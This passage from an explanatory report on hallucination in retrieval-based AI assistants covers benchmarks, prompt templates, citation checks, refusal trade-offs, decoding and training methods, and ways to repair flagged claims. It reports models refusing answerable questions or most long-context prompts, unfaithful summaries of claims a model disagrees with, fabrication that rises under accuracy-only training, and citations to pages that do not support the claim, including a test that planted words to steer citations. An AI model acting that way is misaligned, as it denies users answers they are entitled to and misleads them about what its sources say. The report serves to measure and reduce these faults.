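To find out whether the reasoning itself caused the errors, Vectara gave R1's reasoning to V3 and had V3 write the summary. V3's error rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead prompted V3 with "Let's think step-by-step", the rate fell to 1.5%. Writing out intermediate steps therefore didn't make V3 worse, but the training that produced R1 could still have made it more likely to add information.

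Many of R1's additions were true. One summary called the television show *Weekly Idol* South Korean, which the short source text didn't mention. Another added that the film *Rio* is animated. Five annotators examined R1's and V3's summaries of 50 articles where HHEM had flagged only one model's summary.

| Model | Faulty summaries | Only harmless additions | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
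| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

In this sample, almost all of the difference between R1 and V3 came from harmless additions. If the same proportions held for every summary that HHEM flagged, the rates for other faults would be about 4.0% for R1 and 2.5% for V3. Those rates are much closer together than the overall rates of 14.3% and 3.9%, but the sample is small, and Vectara warns that the way it was selected may have inflated the share of harmless additions.

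So R1 did lose points for details that a reader would accept. But its instructions were to keep to the passage, and whether an addition is harmless depends on what the summary is for. For example, one article reported that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 called it a cannabis grow house. A newspaper reader would assume the same, but in a police file, adding "cannabis" would specify an offence that wasn't in the source.

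How many of these additions are counted depends on the detector. A plain model judge matched the annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries, because it missed most of the harmless additions, while HHEM matched them on 88%. However, 46 of the 50 summaries were faulty, so a detector that flagged every summary would have matched the annotators on 92%. The 88% figure is therefore weak support for Vectara's argument for using HHEM. On V3's summaries, where flagging everything would not have produced high agreement, HHEM matched the annotators on 70% and the plain judge on 63%.

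Later results don't support a general rule against reasoning models. On FaithJudge's leaderboard, the three best of the twelve models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a later release of R1, all of which can reason before answering. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong, ranked GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode first of 37 models, although its test also covered factual errors about the world. On FACTS, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are near the top, while o3 scores below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. A company choosing a model would learn more from how the model has performed on documents like the company's own than from whether it reasons.

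### Guesses about people and changed dates

None of the three leaderboards has a separate figure for speculation about people or for changed dates. Vectara breaks its rates down by subject, length and complexity, but not by type of error. FaithJudge only separates faulty answers from sound ones. Its judge can explain a verdict, as it did for the chemical plant summary, but the leaderboard counts that summary as one failure whatever the explanation.

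FACTS is especially uninformative about speculation because its task writers were told to avoid requests for "tone analysis or interpretation of author intent", which call for more than reporting what the document says. A model can still volunteer a guess about an author's mood in an ordinary summary, and the judges might flag it, but the test omits the requests most likely to produce such guesses. A customer service team therefore can't use a FACTS score to find out whether its assistant will call people angry or confused.

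An overall error rate can also understate how often date errors affect people who depend on dates. If 200 of an assistant's 1,000 answers contain a date, and the date is wrong in 10 of them, the date error rate is 1% of all answers but 5% of answers with a date. TIDE measures how well models handle dates in customs law, but a developer working with other documents needs to count date errors directly, as a share of the answers that contain a date.

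To measure how often models speculate, people have to read a random sample of answers, because no detector has a known accuracy for speculation. If 1% of answers contained speculation, a sample of 300 would include none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A developer whose reviewers find none in 300 answers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, provided the reviewers would recognise speculation when they saw it.

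## Instructions, training and repair that reduce unsupported content

Developers can reduce unsupported content before, during or after the model generates an answer. Written instructions take the least effort, and developers usually try them first. They work best when the documents have the right dates and the search finds the right passages.

### Microsoft's templates

Microsoft publishes text that developers can paste into the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Under the 2025 version's rules for summaries, the model must not speculate about the author's intent, the document's purpose or sentiment, or anyone's gender, role or position. It must also refer to people by name or as "they", distinguish between speakers, and leave dates and times unchanged.

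These rules specifically cover five of the eight faults in the summary of Rahman's memo: the assumed gender, role and feeling, and both wrong dates. The invented "because" and "most clinics" fall under a general ban on inferred information. No rule directly covers attribution loss. One rule is too strict if taken literally, because it requires "they" or a name even for someone the document calls "she".

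A separate template for assistants that use retrieval repeats most of these rules but adds a ten-step procedure. The model drafts three answers of at least three paragraphs each and chooses the most grounded. It then picks out the longest and considers how to make it longer from the source documents. The final answer has to be "grounded" and "lengthy". This might only make answers tedious when the source is a folder of long reports, but three paragraphs on Rahman's memo would need either repetition or material that the memo doesn't contain.

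Microsoft's 2026 version is far shorter, with three rules for summaries: add no new facts or assumptions, keep the document's tone and meaning, and don't change dates, numbers or names. For questions, the model should take facts only from the supplied sources and state when they don't contain enough information. Microsoft now also advises against conflicting instructions, such as asking for an answer that is both comprehensive and brief. The new version drops the demand for length and the specific rules about intent, gender and roles. Assuming a gender, as in "Mr Rahman", still breaks the rule against assumptions, but a model may need a more specific reminder.

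Microsoft reports no test of either version, so it's unclear whether the shorter rules lead to more speculation or less. A developer could find out by having one model summarise a hundred documents under each version and counting the guesses. Until then, a sensible compromise would be to use the short version and add a specific line for each fault that turns up in the developer's own tests, such as "Don't describe anyone's feelings unless the document does."

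### Tests of similar instructions

Models follow an instruction to keep to the supplied facts. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models 125 questions about facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. When the prompt contained no facts, models told to answer only from the provided facts scored 0.035, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answers. Models told to answer to the best of their knowledge scored 0.299. The instruction blocked almost every answer from memory, as a document-based assistant's instructions should. A reworded version worked at least as well.

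Canedo could not determine how much the instruction worsens answers when the prompt contains the right facts. The strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, which the scoring program handled differently from free text, and changing the program reversed the result.

Instructions are less reliable when a model disagrees with the document. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents that differed only in their main claim. One document in each pair made a claim that models generally accept, and the other made a conflicting one. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized only 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with. Asking a model to reason step by step first can make its summaries less faithful. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share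 of faithful summaries fell from 69.6% to 54.3%.

The researchers then added an explicit instruction to be faithful. The median improvement across 15 models was 8.8 percentage points, and GPT-4o improved by 17.5, but five models got worse. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out these disclaimers by forbidding any added "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", and the model's faithfulness fell by 26.3 points in one category of documents. The test is relevant to the leaflet that misprints 1066 as 1065, but it didn't measure speculation about people or errors in reading dates.

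Some evidence suggests that specific instructions help. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) asked models to check legal citations and changed only the prompt. The new prompt told the model to check that quoted words appear on the cited page and that the page supports the claim, rather than just covering the same topic. It also included an example of a related but wrong page from the right case. Recall on difficult cases rose by between 9.7 and 27.8 percentage points in one collection and between 6.5 and 35.5 in another. These models were checking text rather than writing it, and recall alone doesn't show how many sound citations they rejected.

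Good results under a grounding instruction don't prove that the instruction caused them. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) credits its prompt for faithfulness scores of about 0.90 with every search method. All the methods used the same prompt, so comparing them can't show how much the prompt contributed. Only contradictions lowered the score, so answers written with no documents scored higher, at 0.978.

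### Quoting the documents first

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends extracting quotations before answering questions about long documents. The model copies the relevant passages word for word, then bases its answer only on them. The guide also describes a check after writing, in which the model looks for a quotation to support each claim, deletes any claim that has none, and marks the deletion with empty brackets.

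A search of Rahman's memo for quotations would find nothing about disappointment or who runs the trial, so those claims would likely be removed. "Most clinics are unhappy" might remain, because the sentence about two of the five clinics looks like support.

Anthropic gives no measured effect for either technique. Canedo tested a related prompt that asked for the evidence before the answer. The share of cited facts that matched the supplied ones rose slightly, by 0.028, and answer accuracy fell slightly, by 0.021.

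A stricter method lets the model choose text but not write any. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, tested this on clinical guidelines:

1. The model picks the guideline that covers the question.
2. A program numbers the guideline's lines and passes them to the model.
3. The model returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question.
4. The program looks up those lines and displays them unchanged.

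The answer can't contain an invented dose, because the model selects existing lines by number instead of writing the text. At best, the selected lines contained 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers, which was better than asking the model to copy the relevant sentences. Prompts that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences gave more precise results but left out relevant material. For one of the three collections, the researchers had built the reference answers by selecting guideline lines, which probably favoured the line-number method there.

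Copying the text exactly doesn't guarantee a good answer. If the model picks the wrong guideline, the advice may be wrong even though every line is genuine. A copied line can also lose its context. For example, "ends next Friday" is unclear without the date of the memo. The method works better for questions about protocols, where exact wording matters, than for questions that require comparison or calculation.

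### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation lets a reader check one claim without rereading the whole document. Some products build citations into the system instead of relying on a prompt. In a feature Anthropic introduced for earlier Claude models, a program splits each document into sentences, the model attaches references to its claims, and the program uses those references to retrieve the cited text. Anthropic guarantees that each reference points to a real place in a supplied document, but not that the text there supports the claim. For example, the claim "Most clinics are unhappy" could carry a valid reference to the sentence about two of the five clinics.

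Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured this difference in reports that 14 models wrote from web searches. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page covered the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. For GPT-5.4, 100% of the links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 48% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 77%.

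The scoring was strict. It treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and it failed a claim if the model judge was uncertain. Still, when the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These agents chose their own web pages, so an assistant with a fixed set of documents may do better.

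A model can also cite a passage because its wording resembles the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, who plays the Joker in a Batman film. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into an unrelated passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the article about Ledger was still available.

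The citation followed the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but this figure measures how often their trap worked, not how often ordinary citations are wrong. Real documents contain similar traps, such as reports from two different years with nearly identical sentences.

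A detector should check each claim against the passage it cites. The assistant should display that passage next to the claim, because a reader given only a link to a 60-page file has to search the file for it.

### Declining to answer

When the documents don't answer a question, the assistant should say so. There are several ways to make that decision. The developer can leave it to the model through an instruction, have another model judge whether the passages are sufficient, or withhold answers whose confidence or support score falls below a threshold. All of them trade errors against coverage:

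coverage = questions answered / all questions

error rate = wrong answers / questions answered

*PrismRAG* (2025) compared prompts for answering questions from retrieved passages. One revision put more emphasis on saying "I don't know" when the information was insufficient.

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 18.4% | 11.7% | 20.8% |
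| More emphasis on "I don't know" | 63.2% | 15.5% | 21.4% | 19.7% |

The revised prompt reduced wrong answers mainly because the model answered fewer questions. For every 100 questions, it gave about three fewer wrong answers and about seven fewer correct ones. Withholding answers at random would have left the last column at 20.8%, so the model's choice of which answers to withhold was barely better than chance. The revision also changed other steps, so the emphasis on "I don't know" may not explain the whole effect.

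Factors other than instructions also affect how often a product declines. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three products on 1,000 questions, 982 of which had answers in the document collection. The company that ran the test sells one of the products, which declined 11.1% of the time, compared with 3.3% for one rival and 0.2% for the other. Only the rivals, from OpenAI and Google, had an instruction to decline when necessary. If the 11.1% covers all 1,000 questions, at least 93 of the 111 refusals were for questions that had answers in the collection. In some of those cases, the search may have missed the relevant passage, and the model would then have been right to decline.

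Long inputs can also cause refusals. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked models questions based on a false premise, where the best response is to point out the mistake. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions with 2,000 tokens of context but refused 90% with 128,000. A developer who tests only short files could badly underestimate how often an assistant will refuse.

An assistant can often answer part of a question instead of refusing all of it. If a user asks whether the trial ended because of Dr Lee's complaint, the assistant can reply that the memo gives no reason for the end date and mentions the complaint separately. In its 2026 guidance, Microsoft also suggests asking a clarifying question, which would help when a user asks about "the deadline" and the file contains several.

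### Changing how the model chooses words

Developers who run their own model can make it rely more on the documents as it writes. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the same comparison as context sensitivity, with and without the documents, but for each token as the model writes. It then favours the tokens that the documents make more likely:

score(token) = p(token | with documents) × [p(token | with documents) / p(token | without documents)]^α

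The system rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The setting α controls the strength of the effect, and α = 0 gives the ordinary probabilities.

Suppose the model has the leaflet with the misprint. With the leaflet, it gives "1065" a probability of 45% and "1066" a probability of 55%. Without the leaflet, the probabilities are 1% and 99%. If α is 0.5, the scores are

1065: 0.45 × (0.45 / 0.01)^0.5 = 3.02

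1066: 0.55 × (0.55 / 0.99)^0.5 = 0.41

After rescaling, "1065" has a probability of 88%, so the assistant will usually report what the leaflet says.

The method makes the documents more influential, but it doesn't check whether the model has interpreted them correctly, so it could reinforce a misreading of a date such as "4 March". It also doesn't make the model decline to answer. If the documents contain nothing relevant, the two sets of probabilities will be similar, and the method won't prevent an answer from memory. A high α can favour odd words just because they were very improbable without the documents. The second calculation takes extra computing power, and companies that use a closed model usually can't get the probabilities they would need.

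### Training with a reward for grounded answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, training doesn't reward the model for using its sources faithfully. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system trained with rewards for both accuracy and faithfulness to the evidence. A gate withholds credit for correct answers that aren't faithful. The researchers removed parts of the training to see what each contributed.

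| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only, no reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without faithfulness rewards | 74.8% | 28.5% |
| With faithfulness rewards but no gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Full system | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Without the faithfulness rewards, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by five points and fabrication by twelve. Adding the rewards cut fabrication to 4.7% without lowering accuracy. The last three versions were almost equally accurate, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the changes in fabrication.

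Khan and Bhuyan also found that rewarding correct answers doesn't improve citations. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from Qwen2.5 7B. The agents followed planted words about as often as the original model did, and one did slightly worse. The test could detect a difference of about seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one.

A training method called *GRACE* (not the reasoning test of the same name) rewards a model for recognising when the evidence is insufficient. Its developers took questions with known supporting passages and removed those passages from half of the examples. The model has to either quote its evidence or warn that the evidence is insufficient. The reward works as follows:

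- An answer in the wrong format gets 0.
- An answer in the right format that misjudges whether the evidence is sufficient gets 0.5.
- A correct warning that the evidence is insufficient gets 1.5.
- A correct decision to use the evidence gets 1.5, plus points for how closely the quotation and the answer match the reference versions.

After warning the reader, the model may still answer from memory, but it receives no reward for doing so. That answer is ungrounded, but the reader knows this. The table compares versions of Qwen3 4B on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. ARENA and TrustAlign are earlier training methods.

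| Version | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| TrustAlign | 36.8% | 61.0% |
| *GRACE* | 74.3% | 74.9% |

ARENA's reward made no allowance for missing evidence, and the model learned to answer even when evidence was missing. TrustAlign made the model too cautious. *GRACE* did best overall, but the model answered 55 fewer of the 1,200 answerable questions correctly while handling 82 more of the 251 unanswerable ones properly. At these rates, the training would reduce the total number of correct responses if fewer than about 12% of the questions were unanswerable. It could still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. On HotpotQA, the other test set, the model improved on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The researchers trained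 only small models and didn't repeat their runs.

Preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to prefer the one marked as better, can also help. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt such pairs so that the faithful summary was always marked as better, even when the document made a false or offensive claim. Before the change, the share of faithful summaries was 21.6 percentage points lower for documents the model disagreed with than for those it agreed with. Afterwards, the difference was 10.7 points.

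### Deleting, replacing and rewriting claims

When a detector flags an answer, the system has to do something with it. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three kinds of repair on RAGTruth. Their detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, which a program split into 7,926 claims. A second model estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and 3,014 claims fell below 50%. The researchers then repaired these in three ways:

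- Deletion removed the claim.
- Replacement substituted the source passage that shared the most words with the claim, or deleted the claim if that passage failed a check.
- Rewriting had a model correct the claim. If the new version failed the check, the system tried replacement and then deletion.

The check rejected any new text that contained numbers, dates or names missing from the source, or that the second model still flagged as unsupported. It accepted 913 of the 1,686 rewrites. Three model judges then looked for unsupported text in the results.

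| Repair | Text kept | Claims kept | Still faulty (Qwen) | Still faulty (Llama) | Still faulty (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64.3% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | About 75% | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80.1% | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion left the fewest faulty answers and the least text, while rewriting left the most of both. Deleting every answer completely would have scored 0% in the last three columns, so a low rate alone isn't enough to recommend a method.

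How much text is kept is also a poor measure of usefulness, and the researchers didn't ask readers which version they preferred. One answer described a restaurant's ambience as "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The replacement was a complaint from the source that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The complaint is grounded and counts as kept text, but it doesn't describe the ambience. Rewriting did better here, reducing the claim to "The ambiance is classy and casual."

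The repairs also changed many answers that may have been fine. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that had no errors according to RAGTruth's original labels. Only 40% of the claims that the second model rejected overlapped with text the annotators had marked. Some of the other rejected claims were probably real errors that the annotators had missed, as happened elsewhere in RAGTruth. The judges' verdicts are no more certain than the labels, since the judges found faults in at least 74% of the answers labelled clean. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

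*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tried corrective steps on answers to scientific questions and found no statistically significant improvement in how well the citations supported the claims. A repair loop needs a stopping point. Kamelhar's system for diagnosing computer faults allows a fixed number of new investigations and then returns the report flagged as degraded.

Microsoft labels the correction feature of its groundedness service a preview and gives no accuracy figures for it. In the example with a patient's name, the service changes "Kevin" to "Jane" to match the source. This is right if the source is the correct patient's file, but if the search returned another patient's file, the service would replace the right name with the wrong one.

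Microsoft lists less manual review as one benefit of the feature. But for names, doses and dates, a developer should keep the original answer and show a reviewer what changed, because a mismatch between the answer and the source can be a sign that the search found the wrong document.

### The memo's answer, corrected

Each kind of repair would do something different to the faulty summary of Rahman's memo.

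| Faulty words | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is disappointed with it" | Removed | Removed, since the memo has no matching text | Removed |
| "will end on 11 December" | Removed | "ends next Friday" | "would end 'next Friday', probably 20 March" |
| "Most clinics are unhappy" | Removed | "Two of the five clinics have asked to leave it." | "Two of the five clinics had asked to leave." |
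| "due on 4 March" | Removed | "due 03/04/2026" | "due on 03/04/2026, presumably 3 April" |

Deletion would leave almost nothing, because nearly every part of the summary is faulty. Replacement would produce accurate quotations, but somebody reading "ends next Friday" in December would be misled. Rewriting gives the best result here if the model has the memo's date and states its uncertainty. On 6 December 2026, the assistant could answer:

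> In a memo on Thursday 12 March 2026, A. Rahman wrote that the trial of the new intake form would end "next Friday", which probably means 20 March but could mean 13 March. Two of the five clinics had asked to leave the trial. Rahman also reported that Dr Lee said the form slows the nurses down. Rahman didn't explain why the trial was ending or why the clinics wanted to leave. Final reports were due on 03/04/2026, presumably 3 April, since 4 March had already passed when Rahman wrote. The memo doesn't show whether the trial ended or the reports arrived on time.

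This answer is longer than the memo. A user who wants only the main points could get a shorter version: "The intake form trial was due to end in March 2026, and two of the five clinics had asked to leave. Final reports were due on 03/04/2026." It keeps the deadline as Rahman wrote it, and the assistant can explain the likely meaning if the user asks.
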